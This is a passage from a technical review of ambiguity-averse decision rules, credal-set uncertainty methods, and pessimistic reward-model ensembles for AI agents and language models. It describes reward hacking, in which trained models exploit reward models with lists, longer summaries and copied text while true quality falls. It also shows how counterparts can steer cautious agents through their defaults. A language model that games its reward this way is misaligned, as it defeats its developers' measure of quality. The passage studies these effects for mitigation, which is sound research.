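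Both sides gain, so it would be odd to call this exploitation. But if the investor is at the maxmin extreme and the regulator is neutral towards ambiguity, the regulator can come close to its best payoff while the investor gets no benefit from the communication. Cheng and colleagues also prove that the sender never gains when a receiver of the kind they study has only two actions. The doctor has only two, so the company succeeded in that example only because the doctor failed to keep to a plan.

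### Whether the preference itself is at fault

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that economists should not treat Ellsberg's pattern as rational. They say that treating it as rational leads to behaviour most economists would consider absurd, including aversion to information and sensitivity to irrelevant sunk costs. They also criticize the field for lacking a useful notion of updating. They explain Ellsberg's pattern as a rule of thumb that serves people well when others can manipulate the odds, but that people misapply in the laboratory.

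The models of deliberate ambiguity complicate that explanation. In these models, the counterpart manipulates what the agent knows about the odds, and the manipulation works because the agent is cautious. A rule of thumb that protects people from rigged bets can therefore still expose them to exploitation through vague contracts and studies.

Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees that the literature has not shown Ellsberg's choices to be rational responses to ambiguity. Nehring proposes that a rational agent should aim for robust choices instead of avoiding ambiguity, and that robust choices can legitimately depend on context. Other economists replied that ambiguity-averse preferences help explain economic behaviour whether or not those preferences are rational.

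For AI agent design, Al-Najjar and Weinstein's objection is strongest against maxmin combined with separate updating, the combination the dealer exploits. An agent that keeps to its plan has no reason to avoid the letter. But its choice then depends on what it would have done after a letter it never saw, and critics who object to sunk-cost reasoning may object to that too. Nehring's view also has a practical drawback, because whoever arranges the context can steer an agent whose choices depend on it.

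### Steering through the default

An agent that follows the status quo rule is safe from the dealer. If it starts with bet A, it pays 0.90 for bet B, because B is worth more under both distributions. After it sees the letter, it keeps B, because A is now better under only one distribution.

More generally, no series of voluntary trades can leave such an agent with its original holdings but less money. The agent accepts a trade only if an ordinary Bayesian would accept it under every distribution in the agent's credal set. A cycle that was certain to lose money would have a negative total value under every distribution, so the agent would refuse at least one of its trades.

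However, other people can still choose where the agent ends up. In Ellsberg's urn, it keeps whichever ticket somebody gives it first, red or black. A software supplier could exploit this by preinstalling its own product. The agent would replace that product only with something better under every distribution, and if the product is complicated, no such alternative may exist.

The order of offers also matters. Suppose the agent's current option is worth 10 under each of two distributions. One alternative is worth 12 and 11, and another is worth 11 and 20. The agent accepts whichever alternative it sees first and then refuses the other. A seller can therefore keep the agent from taking the second alternative by offering the first one before it.

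The agent can even lose money for certain if somebody else can change its default. Suppose it holds a red ticket, worth $30, and $29 in cash. A platform that manages its account announces that it will replace both with a black ticket unless the agent objects. If the agent treats the announced change as its default, it will not object, because the black ticket could be worth $60 and the red ticket and cash are worth $59. Later the platform announces that it will replace the black ticket with a red one. The agent again doesn't object, because the black ticket could be worth nothing. It now has a red ticket again, but has lost the $29.

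The guarantee against losing cycles does not apply here, because the agent only failed to object to the changes and never agreed to a trade that all its distributions favoured. A designer could reduce this risk by having the agent remember its earlier holdings and object to any change that would leave it with something worse than one of them under every distribution. In the example, the agent would then refuse the second change and keep the black ticket. The designer could also specify that only the agent's own decisions can change its default.

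A maxmin agent has no default, but people can steer it in a similar way by deciding which option has known odds. In Cheng's main example, a politician wants a voter to keep an existing policy whose results are known. The best precise information persuades the voter three quarters of the time, while ambiguous information always works if the voter updates each distribution separately.

### From economic models to AI agents

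Two papers from 2025 extend the theory. *Succinct Ambiguous Contracts* limits the number of payment rules a contract can contain, and *Ambiguous Persuasion with Prior Ambiguity* studies senders and receivers who both start with a credal set. Neither paper tests its models on an AI system, nor does the 2026 revision by Cheng and colleagues, so any lesson for such systems has to be inferred from models of buyers, doctors and workers.

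Some of the assumptions may fit software better than people. The counterpart has to know the agent's decision rule, which it could learn by making many small offers to copies of the same agent. But a designer can program an agent to follow a plan or the result of a coin toss, which people often find hard to do. The counterpart must also create real ambiguity, because if the agent can work out which code or payment rule the counterpart is likely to use, the agent's credal set shrinks and so does the opportunity to exploit it.

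## Experiments on whether neural networks can represent their own ignorance

In all the models of exploitation, the agent already has a credal set. An ordinary neural network instead gives each input a single probability distribution over the possible answers, and it may assign 99% probability to one answer even when an image is unlike anything in its training data. Maxmin, maximality and the status quo rule all need a set of distributions that is narrow where the system has good evidence and wide where it has little. If the set is too narrow on an unfamiliar input, a maxmin agent takes risks as readily as an ordinary Bayesian, and if the set is wide on every input, the agent is too cautious even where it has good evidence.

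Machine learning researchers call uncertainty epistemic if more data could reduce it and aleatoric if it comes from chance in the world. After a million tosses of a fair coin, only aleatoric uncertainty remains about the next toss. The experiments below test whether a network's measured epistemic uncertainty rises where it should.

### From several networks to a credal set

Most methods start from a deep ensemble, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues introduced in 2017. A developer trains several networks, often five, on the same data from different random starting weights and averages their predictions. The networks tend to agree where the data determine the answer. Elsewhere, their different starting weights may lead to different answers, so disagreement is a sign of ignorance.

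In *Credal Wrapper of Model Averaging for Uncertainty Estimation in Classification*, Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues (2025) turn these predictions into a credal set. For each class, they take the lowest and highest probabilities that any network gives it. The set contains every distribution that stays within these limits.

Suppose three networks estimate the probability that an action is safe as 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, giving an interval from 0.6 to 0.9. If the action gains 1 when safe and loses 2 when dangerous, its expected value is 0.3 under the average prediction and −0.2 under the lowest, 0.6. A maxmin agent would therefore reject the action, even though an agent using the average prediction would take it.

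To compare inputs, researchers reduce the set to a single number using Shannon entropy. For two classes with probabilities p and 1 − p, this is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 0 bits when one class is certain and 1 bit when both are equally likely. The upper and lower entropies are the largest and smallest values of H in the set. Between 0.6 and 0.9, H is largest at 0.6 (0.971) and smallest at 0.9 (0.469). The gap of 0.502 bits is the measure of epistemic uncertainty. A plain deep ensemble uses another measure, the entropy of the average prediction minus the average of the networks' entropies.

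| Three networks' probabilities of "safe" | Upper entropy | Lower entropy | Gap | Plain ensemble's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.971 | 0.469 | 0.502 | 0.063 |
| 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 | 0.354 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0 | 0 |

The networks in the second row disagree far more than those in the first, but the gap hardly grows, because entropy falls on both sides of 0.5. The width of the interval would show the greater disagreement, but Wang and colleagues note that it works as a measure only when there are two classes. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (2026) cites a finding that the set's volume is also not very effective when there are more than two classes. A maxmin agent can use the set directly, without such a measure, but most experiments judge the sets by the gap.

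### Building the set during training

In *Credal Deep Ensembles for Uncertainty Quantification* (Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues, 2024), each network outputs a lower and an upper probability for every class. Training fits the upper probabilities to all the examples in a batch and the lower probabilities to the half they fit worst. These harder examples stand in for future data that may differ from the training data. The ensemble averages the intervals of five such networks.

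*Credal Bayesian Deep Learning* (2023) starts from Bayesian neural networks, which keep a probability distribution over their weights. It trains one network for each combination of several priors and likelihoods, so three priors and two likelihoods require six networks. It then takes all mixtures of the networks' predictions as the credal set. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) objects to the amount of computation this requires and points out that the set of priors still depends on random initialization. Such a set does not represent anyone's considered range of opinion.

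*Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* (Löhr, Mohr and colleagues, 2025) gives the set a clearer meaning. A model is plausible enough to include if it gives the training data at least a fraction α of the probability that the best-fitting model gives. Suppose a coin lands heads in six of ten tosses. The best-fitting probability of heads is 0.6, and a fair coin is 82% as likely as a coin with that bias to produce those tosses. The set therefore includes the fair coin at α = 0.8 but not at α = 0.9.

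Fully trained networks cluster near the best fit, so Löhr and colleagues stop training some of them early. With α = 0.8 and five networks, the networks would end at relative likelihoods of 0.8, 0.85, 0.9, 0.95 and 1. The researchers also start each network almost certain of one class, with different networks favouring different classes, so that the ensemble begins in complete disagreement and training has to remove it.

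### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The usual test is to train networks on one collection of images and then mix in images from another. The score, called AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image receives a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing scores 50%. The two papers by Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues report AUROC scores for ensembles of five networks of the same design, averaged over 15 runs.

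| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Deep ensemble | Credal wrapper | Credal deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | House numbers | 89.6% | 93.8% | 96.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 86.9% | 88.8% | 88.1% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | House numbers | 73.8% | 80.2% | 78.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 78.8% | 81.0% | 82.5% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | ImageNet-O | 65.0% and 65.7% | 66.2% | 67.8% |

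The wrapper needs no further training, so its gains come entirely from better summarizing the disagreements already in the ensemble. The last row is the most relevant to safety, because ImageNet-O consists of images that classifiers tend to mistake for familiar ones. Given a familiar image and one from ImageNet-O, even the best method assigns more uncertainty to the familiar one about a third of the time.

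Credal deep ensembles were also more accurate than deep ensembles, slightly on CIFAR-10 (93.7% against 93.3%) and clearly on CIFAR-100 (about 79.6% against 75.8%). Calibration error, the average difference between a network's confidence and its accuracy, was about 1 percentage point for credal ensembles on CIFAR-10, against 1.3 for deep ensembles. On ImageNet it was 24 points for the deep ensemble, 17 for the credal ensemble's upper probabilities and 59 for its lower ones. The lower probabilities apparently averaged about 20% for answers that were right 78% of the time. A lower bound doesn't have to match the success rate, but a maxmin agent that relied on these would be extremely cautious about images the system usually classifies correctly.

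The credal wrapper left accuracy almost unchanged. On CIFAR-10 images corrupted with noise, blur and similar distortions, it reduced one ensemble's calibration error from 30 points to 22, but on clean images the error rose from 1.8 to 2.5.

Computing the set takes little computation compared with training the networks. Adding interval outputs to a single ImageNet network raised its running time from 5.5 to 5.7 milliseconds per image. Finding the upper and lower entropies took longer, about 109 milliseconds per image with 100 classes. Merging the least likely classes until 20 remained cut this to 11 milliseconds and lowered detection performance by less than half a percentage point.

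A broader benchmark gave less favourable results. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) compared many methods on ImageNet in November 2026. When a system could decline to answer its most uncertain cases, a single ordinary network did nearly as well as the best methods. Deep ensembles and relative-likelihood sets were clearly better than the single network at detecting very unfamiliar images. The best methods included both credal sets and ordinary distributions over distributions, which suggests that the quality of the ensemble matters more than how it expresses uncertainty.

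The benchmark also tested whether developers can use epistemic uncertainty to choose which examples to label next. On two tabular datasets, most methods did no better than choosing examples at random. Total uncertainty, which also includes chance, was a better guide than epistemic uncertainty alone. Hofman and colleagues suggest that the problem may be the estimates rather than the idea. They may be right, but a cautious agent would have to use the same estimates.

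### Whether the set contains the truth

Maxmin's guarantee holds only if the true distribution is in the set, which a high detection score does not ensure. Coverage is the proportion of inputs for which the set contains the true distribution. Researchers can measure it only where they know that distribution, so they use datasets in which many people labelled each item. In ChaosNLI, 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another. If 60 say it follows, 30 say it might and 10 say it contradicts the first, the researchers treat (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) as the true distribution.

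Löhr and colleagues believe theirs was the first systematic comparison of credal methods on coverage. On ChaosNLI, credal sets from ordinary ensembles had low coverage, while relative-likelihood sets could reach high coverage but were wider. The networks from credal deep ensembles came close to predicting a single distribution and had low coverage, although they were good at detecting unfamiliar images.

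The two goals can conflict within a single method. Lowering α enlarges the set, which makes it more likely to contain the truth. The table gives AUROC scores from the same paper for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| Method | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credal wrapper | 95.7% | 91.6% | 89.0% |
| Credal Bayesian networks | 90.7% | 88.0% | 85.9% |
| Relative likelihood, α = 1 | 94.8% | 91.6% | 88.9% |
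| Relative likelihood, α = 0.8 | 90.6% | 88.4% | 86.5% |
| Relative likelihood, α = 0.4 | 73.9% | 79.6% | 78.8% |
| Relative likelihood, α = 0.2 | 58.2% | 70.0% | 69.8% |

With a small α, the sets are wide for familiar images too, so their width no longer distinguishes what the system has learned from what it hasn't. Lowering α to make a maxmin agent safer would therefore also make it cautious about familiar inputs, where the caution isn't justified.

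Detection scores are also a poor guide to how wide the sets should be, because they depend only on the ranking of inputs. In credal deep ensembles, the developer chooses what share of each batch counts as hard. When Wang and colleagues raised this share from 50% to about 97%, the average entropy gap fell from 0.36 to 0.02 bits on familiar images and from 1.61 to 0.16 bits on house numbers. Detection scores for Tiny ImageNet images stayed between 88% and 90% throughout. A maxmin agent could behave very differently at the two settings, but these scores give no reason to prefer either.

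No dataset records how uncertain a network ought to be. Votes on ChaosNLI measure disagreement among people, and nobody knows the true distribution over labels when a classifier of animals and vehicles is shown a house number. Coverage tests need a true distribution to compare against, so they work best on familiar kinds of input, where the system least needs protection.

Conformal prediction uses held-out examples to decide how large a set of answers must be, and its standard guarantee holds only on average over inputs. Hofman and colleagues tested four such methods on MiceBone, a dataset with labels from several people. The sets contained the right answer about 90% of the time overall, as intended, but reached 90% on only 74% to 79% of individual inputs. A method can therefore meet its target on average and still fail on the inputs that the system understands worst.

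### Why training does not teach a network its own ignorance

Evidential deep learning aims to use less computation than an ensemble by training one network to output a distribution over probability distributions. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) argues that the losses proposed for this purpose do not reward the network for representing its ignorance faithfully.

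A coin example shows why it is hard to train a learner to report its own uncertainty. Suppose one learner sees 7 heads in 10 tosses and another sees 700 in 1,000. The second should be much surer of the coin's bias. Each learner reports a distribution Q over possible biases. If the loss is the average over Q of how badly each bias fits the tosses, it rewards overconfidence, because both learners do best by reporting complete certainty that the bias is 0.7. Any other bias fits worse. If the loss depends only on the average bias under Q, it does not penalize overconfidence, because certainty of 0.7 scores the same as an even split between 0.4 and 1. Adding a reward for spread helps only if the designer already knows how much spread the evidence justifies.

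Wang and colleagues summarize a 2024 follow-up by Juergens, Meinert and colleagues as showing that evidential methods often fail to represent epistemic uncertainty faithfully, and that the numbers they produce have no meaningful quantitative interpretation. Consistent with this, both evidential methods in the 2026 benchmark did worse than a single ordinary network at declining uncertain cases and were among the worst at detecting unfamiliar images. *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* (2025) tries to improve the evidential approach by replacing its single likelihood with a set of likelihoods.

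The argument largely does not apply to ensembles, because each network minimizes an ordinary loss and the measure of ignorance comes from comparing networks. But all the members train on the same data, usually with the same design, so they can make the same mistake. If the training data contain nothing about the bypass valve in the earlier plant example, five networks may all predict that opening it is harmless. The credal set is then a single wrong prediction, as in the third row of the first table, and maxmin gives no protection. Löhr and colleagues cite evidence that ordinary ensemble training reduces the diversity of the members' predictions.

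The problem may be worse in large models. According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), Kirsch showed in 2025 that implicit weight sharing can make nominally independent ensemble members behave like far fewer models. Adding members would then make the ensemble seem to draw on more information while adding few independent predictions.

Supporters of credal methods reply that these failures show the need for a better representation. Manchingal and Cuzzolin argued in 2025 that machine learning puts too much weight on fitting data, and that models should also represent what they don't know, using sets and other tools beyond a single distribution. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) supports this approach with the calibration and detection results of credal deep ensembles. The argument for representing ignorance is convincing, but the detection results are weaker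 evidence for credal sets in particular, because ordinary ensembles were also among the best methods in the 2026 benchmark.

### Large models

Training five copies of a very large language model is rarely practical. Some researchers instead train several small sets of adjustments to one shared model. This takes much less compute, but the resulting ensemble members share most of their weights.

*Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (Hofman, Löhr and colleagues, 2026) computes upper and lower probabilities for each class from a single trained model. For each class, the method raises or lowers the model's score by the same amount on every input until the likelihood of the training data falls to a fraction α of its original value. The largest shifts in each direction give the class's upper and lower probabilities. The paper applies the method to CLIP, which matches images with text,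 and to TabPFN, a large model for tables. On CIFAR-10, the method detected unfamiliar images slightly less well than ensembles, some of which needed ten networks.

A fixed shift multiplies a class's odds by the same factor on every input. If the factor is 3, a probability of 0.5 becomes an interval from 0.25 to 0.75, while 0.99 becomes one from 0.97 to 0.997. Two inputs with the same predicted probabilities therefore get the same intervals, even if one resembles thousands of training examples and the other resembles none. The method can detect an unfamiliar input only if the original model was already unsure about it.

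An October 2026 proposal comes closer to what a cautious agent needs. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, count the training examples that lie near an input in the network's internal representation, with closer examples counting for more. If this total is e and the nearby examples suggest a distribution p̂, the method first collects every distribution p for which

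KL(p̂‖p) ≤ log(1/α) / e.

This gives a range of probabilities for each class, and the credal set consists of the distributions within those ranges. Suppose the nearby examples favour one of two classes by nine to one and α is 0.1. The other class's upper probability is then about 18% when e is 100, 40% when e is 10 and 95% when e is 1. The set therefore widens where data are sparse, even if the network's own prediction is confident.

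The method combines the set with a maxmin rule that considers only losses above a threshold. In reported tests on classification, shifted data and reinforcement learning, it reliably avoided catastrophic decisions with little loss of average performance. It still relies on the network to recognize unfamiliar inputs. If the network represents an unfamiliar input as similar to ordinary ones, e is high and the set is narrow.

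Language models are also harder to assess because they can express one answer in many ways. The software that Hofman, Damke and colleagues present includes semantic entropy, which samples several responses to a prompt, groups those with the same meaning and computes the entropy of the groups. If seven of ten responses name one city and three name another, the entropy is 0.88 bits. If the model gives the same wrong city every time, the entropy is zero. Answers can also vary because the question is vague rather than because the model lacks knowledge, so the software includes a method that clarifies the prompt to separate the two causes. *XU-RS* (2026) concerns the width of credal sets in language models that assign probabilities to sets of possibilities instead of single ones. This work is recent, and most experiments on coverage and detection still use classifiers.

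### Compared with the sets in the theorems

Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem requires a far larger set than any of these methods builds. In the earlier example, the agent had to consider hypotheses with a weight of only one in 200 million. Even if training drew five networks at random according to their posterior weights, the chance of including a particular such hypothesis would be about one in 40 million. Bengio and colleagues' guardrail only needs the set to include the true theory. If the truth's weight had fallen to 0.005, five draws would include it about 2.5% of the time, and reaching a 99% chance would take more than 900 draws.

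Training pushes every member of a real ensemble towards a good fit, so the members are not random draws of this kind. Intervals partly compensate because they include every value between the members' predictions, and so can contain the true probability of harm even if no member is the true model. But if every member's prediction is below 1%, the interval will miss a true probability above 1%.

The theorems also use hypotheses about whole sequences of actions and observations, whereas these methods usually build a separate set for each input. This discards information about which predictions belong together. Suppose one network gives valve A a 90% chance of causing a leak and valve B a 10% chance, and a second network gives the reverse. Under either network, opening both valves causes one leak on average. An agent that kept only a separate interval for each valve, from 10% to 90%, would allow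 for an average as high as 1.8 leaks, which neither network predicts.

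## Experiments on pessimistic reward models

Some researchers use an ensemble of reward models as a credal set when they train language models. A reward model is a network that predicts how people would rate an answer. It learns from a limited sample of ratings, so it overrates some answers, and a language model trained to maximize its score increasingly produces those answers. The score keeps rising while the real quality of the answers peaks and then falls. Researchers call this reward over-optimization, and it is a form of reward hacking.

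An ensemble may help if its members make different mistakes, because an answer that one of them overrates can still get a sensible score from the others. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for turning the scores R₁, …, R_k into a single reward:

- the mean of the scores
- the minimum, min R_i
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores

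The mean is not pessimistic, since one member's large overestimate can raise it. The minimum overrates an answer only if every member does. The variance penalty lowers the reward for answers on which the members' scores differ.

The minimum is stricter than maxmin over whole policies because it takes the lowest score for each answer separately. Suppose one reward model scores answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, and another does the reverse. Choosing between the answers by coin toss has an expected score of 0.5 under either model, but the minimum rule values the coin toss at 0, with no credit for hedging.

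### One formula for three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one worst-case problem. Start with a distribution p over rewards, such as equal weight on every member of the ensemble. An adversary can shift weight towards the harsher members, but pays β times the KL divergence between the new weights q and the old ones. The effective reward is

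min over q of { E_q[r] + β KL(q‖p) } = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

The adversary does best by multiplying each member's weight by exp(−r/β) and rescaling, and substituting those weights gives the right-hand side. The formula approaches the mean when β is very large, because the penalty on shifting weight dominates, and the minimum as β approaches zero, because that penalty vanishes. In between, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, plus terms for skew and other features of the distribution. Those extra terms are zero if the scores are normally distributed, so the variance penalty is then exact with λ = 1/(2β).

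Suppose ten models score a suspicious answer. Eight give it 1 and two flag it with −1, so the mean is 0.6 and the variance is 0.64.

| β | Adversary's weight on the two models that flag the answer | Worst-case formula | Variance penalty, λ = 1/(2β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23% | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 65% | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | Over 99.9% | −0.84 | −2.60 |

If all ten models score a plainer answer at 0.5, that answer ranks below the suspicious one when β is 10 and above it when β is 0.1.

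At the smallest β, the variance penalty gives this answer a value far below the lowest score from any model. Hahami and colleagues point out that no weighting of the models can justify such a value. An agent using the penalty would prefer an answer that all ten models score at −2 to this one, which all ten score at −1 or higher, and even maximality forbids that choice.

They still recommend the variance penalty as a default, because small ensembles estimate anything more detailed poorly. With five models, even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71%. For simplicity, they set β equal to the KL penalty coefficient. With the coefficient of 0.01 that Coste and colleagues used in many runs, λ would be 50, whereas one of those runs used a λ of 0.1. The paper reports no experiments, so it is unclear whether such severe pessimism would work.

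The pessimism also depends on assuming an adversary. Hahami and colleagues show that a Bayesian treatment of the same uncertain rewards gives β log E[exp(r/β)], which raises the reward for disputed answers. With β = 1, the suspicious answer gets a reward of 0.81 instead of 0.18.

### The experiments of 2023

Coste and colleagues adapted a design by Gao and colleagues in which a large reward model replaces human raters. Their large model, with 7 billion parameters, labelled pairs of answers. They trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models on these labels, varying only the random seed. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. They then optimized a language model against the small reward models and measured the true quality of its answers with the large one.

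With best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 answers per prompt, neither using the ensemble's minimum score nor penalizing variance among its scores led to over-optimization, but using the mean score did when the labels were noisy. Compared with single reward models, ensembles improved final quality by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

In reinforcement learning, the two pessimistic rules reduced over-optimization but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty, which did not noticeably reduce quality. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which did reduce quality. With noisy labels, the variance among the members grew by a factor of about 2.5 during training on the mean, but by only 20% with the variance penalty. This suggests that the variance penalty works as intended, by keeping training away from answers on which the members disagree.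 But the judge defines quality in this experiment, so the results cannot reveal flaws that the judge shares with the reward models trained on its labels.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preference data for two of their three tasks and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five models of each size and fine-tuned each one five times per task, producing 25 reward models for every task and size. The 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data but differed in which answers they scored highest. Given 16 summaries, two reward models of the largest size gave the same one the top score 57% of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 40% of the time if they did not.

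Ensembles with separate pretraining therefore had more varied members and generally worked better. The table shows how often a larger reward model scored the answer they selected above an ordinary answer from the base model. The ensembles chose from 64 summaries or 32 assistant replies. The pessimistic rule in the fourth column subtracts the standard deviation instead of the variance.

| Task and size of reward models | Single model | Mean | Mean minus spread | Minimum |
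|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, small | 68.5% | 72.1% | 73.1% | 72.7% |
| Summaries, medium | 79.2% | 85.0% | 84.7% | 84.1% |
| Summaries, large | 85.3% | 90.0% | 89.5% | 88.3% |
| Assistant replies, small | 72.7% | 75.2% | 74.8% | 74.1% |
| Assistant replies, medium | 75.9% | 79.2% | 77.9% | 77.6% |
| Assistant replies, large | 77.9% | 81.6% | 79.7% | 79.2% |

The minimum beat the single model every time, but beat the mean only with the smallest models on summaries. In the other five rows it was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points worse than the mean, probably because it uses only one of the five scores. If the members' errors are independent, normally distributed and equally large, the minimum of five scores is about 50% noisier than their mean. The benefit of using the minimum outweighs this extra noise when one or more members badly overrate an answer, which probably happens more often with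 small models.

### Errors that the members share

Reinforcement learning moves a language model much further from its starting point than best-of-n sampling does, and ensembles sometimes failed under it. With small reward models and the weakest KL penalty, the judge's average score for summaries fell to −1.78 when training used a single reward model and −0.82 when it used the mean of an ensemble. With a penalty ten times as strong, both averages were about −0.4.

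Eisenstein and colleagues also identified tricks that the ensembles rewarded. About half of the assistant replies were lists, compared with 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length and contained longer passages copied from the original text. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became short and left out numbers. Taking the minimum score offers little protection against such tricks, because an answer that every ensemble member overrates still has a high minimum. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimization pushes a model's answers far from the training data, where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong way.

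More varied ensemble members did not solve the problem in a later test. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) averaged the judgments of four language models from different developers, including the model being trained. The trained model's accuracy on school mathematics problems rose at first, then fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising. The experiment did not test a pessimistic rule, which might have done better than the mean.

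How much an ensemble can help depends on the correlation between its members' errors. If each error has variance σ² and any two have correlation ρ, the error of the mean of k models has variance

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

With a correlation of 0.5, five models reduce the variance to 60% of a single model's, and adding more models can't reduce it below 50%. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) studies how searching over many candidates amplifies the remaining error. It cites evidence of correlated failures across large model families, and Gleave and Irving's 2022 finding that an ensemble's estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to its error.

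### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

*From Curiosity to Caution* makes a reward model pessimistic without using an ensemble. It trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers, then subtracts the network's prediction error from the reward. The error is usually larger for unusual answers, so they usually lose more reward. The table gives accuracy when a language model with 3 billion parameters chose from 512 attempts at each problem. The small network was trained only on answers to problems like those in the first row.

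| Problems | Reward model alone, at its best number of attempts | Reward model alone, 512 attempts | With the penalty, 512 attempts | Penalty alone, 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| Harder mathematics | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| Mixed reasoning | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

Here pessimism improved average quality, and more pessimism usually improved it further. In a separate comparison on the school problems, accuracy was 72.5% when the penalty had 20% of the weight and 81.0% when it had 80%. On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer worked best, which suggests that the reward model was a poor guide there. The penalty would do more harm in a task where the best answers are unusual.

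In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) found, across four language models and 15 datasets, that answers that exploited the reward model lay far from ordinary answers in its internal representation. They penalized this distance during training and proved that doing so is equivalent to a pessimistic objective. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, adding the penalty to their redesigned reward model improved results further.

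### Worst-case value and worst-case regret

In their May 2026 paper on regret, Wang and colleagues argue that the usual worst-case rule optimizes the wrong objective. For each prompt, they let an adversary change the scores of the possible answers by a total of at most δ. The usual rule maximizes the policy's worst-case value under these changes, while their method minimizes its worst-case regret, which is the shortfall from the best policy for the same changed scores.

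Suppose three answers score 1, 0.8 and 0, and δ is 3. The value rule gives each answer a probability of one third, because the adversary does most damage by lowering the score of whichever answer is most likely. The regret rule also hedges, but it gives higher-scoring answers more probability: 47%, 40% and 13%. Wang and colleagues prove that if the reward model ranks the answers correctly, the regret rule's true value is at least as high as the value rule's.

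The experiments used a language model with half a billion parameters. The reward model used in training agreed with a separate judge on 85.7% of pairs. The table shows each method's best improvement over the initial model, as measured by the judge and averaged over five runs. PPO and GRPO are standard training algorithms that use a single reward model without pessimism.

| Method | Best improvement according to the judge |
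|---|---|
| Worst-case regret | 1.43 |
| GRPO | 1.27 |
| PPO | 1.20 |
| Ensemble, variance penalty | 1.00 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 |

Using the worst-case value reduced GRPO's improvement by more than a third. The ensemble with a variance penalty did slightly better than the ensemble mean, but both did worse than a single reward model, contrary to the 2023 results. The comparison covers only one small model and uses each method's peak performance. A developer without a trustworthy judge would not know when to stop training, and protection against over-optimization matters most in that situation.

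Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, get better results from worst-case value by using a different set of rewards, all those that have a given correlation with the stated reward under a reference policy. This tightens the guarantee that Laidlaw and colleagues proved. In the earlier example, with a correlation of 0.9, a gain of 0.8 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, the guaranteed improvement rises from 0.40 to 0.46. Across simulated tasks and a language model, the new method had better worst-case scores than Laidlaw and colleagues' method and remained competitive on the true reward. An ensemble improved the language model's true reward only a little.

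### Rare outputs

These experiments measure average scores, win rates or accuracy, which rare, catastrophic outputs barely affect. None of them measures how often a model produces such outputs. An output that scores −100 and occurs once in 100,000 answers lowers the average by only 0.001. A test with one answer to each of 1,000 prompts would have about a 1% chance of including it. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 answers without a failure.

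The worst-case scores that Liu and colleagues report don't fill this gap. The scores use the least favourable reward function but still average over what the policy does. Liu and colleagues also exclude any run in which the policy does something the reference policy never does, and report separately how often this happens. In theory, the worst-case reward for such behaviour has no lower limit, so the scores omit the behaviour about which the least is known.

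The theory of averaging reward models has a similar limitation. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves that a reward model's gains carry over to the true reward if the two are close enough, and calculates how quickly averaging more models brings them closer. But it measures closeness by an average over the base model's outputs. If a reward model is off by 100 on one output in a million and correct on the rest, its root-mean-square error is only 0.1.

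Pessimism could still prevent a rare disaster that does not show up in averages. With the minimum rule, a low score from one ensemble member could be enough to block a dangerous output. But reward models learn mostly from comparisons between ordinary answers, so all the members could score the dangerous output too high, as with the valve in the plant.

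## How language models behave when probabilities are unknown

The direct way to find out how a trained language model treats unknown odds is to offer it some and record what it does, since training it on a pessimistic reward does not reveal this. Researchers have tested models with Ellsberg's urns, questions that have no answer, and tasks with unclear instructions. The models look extremely cautious about the urns and much less cautious about the questions and tasks.

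### Urns

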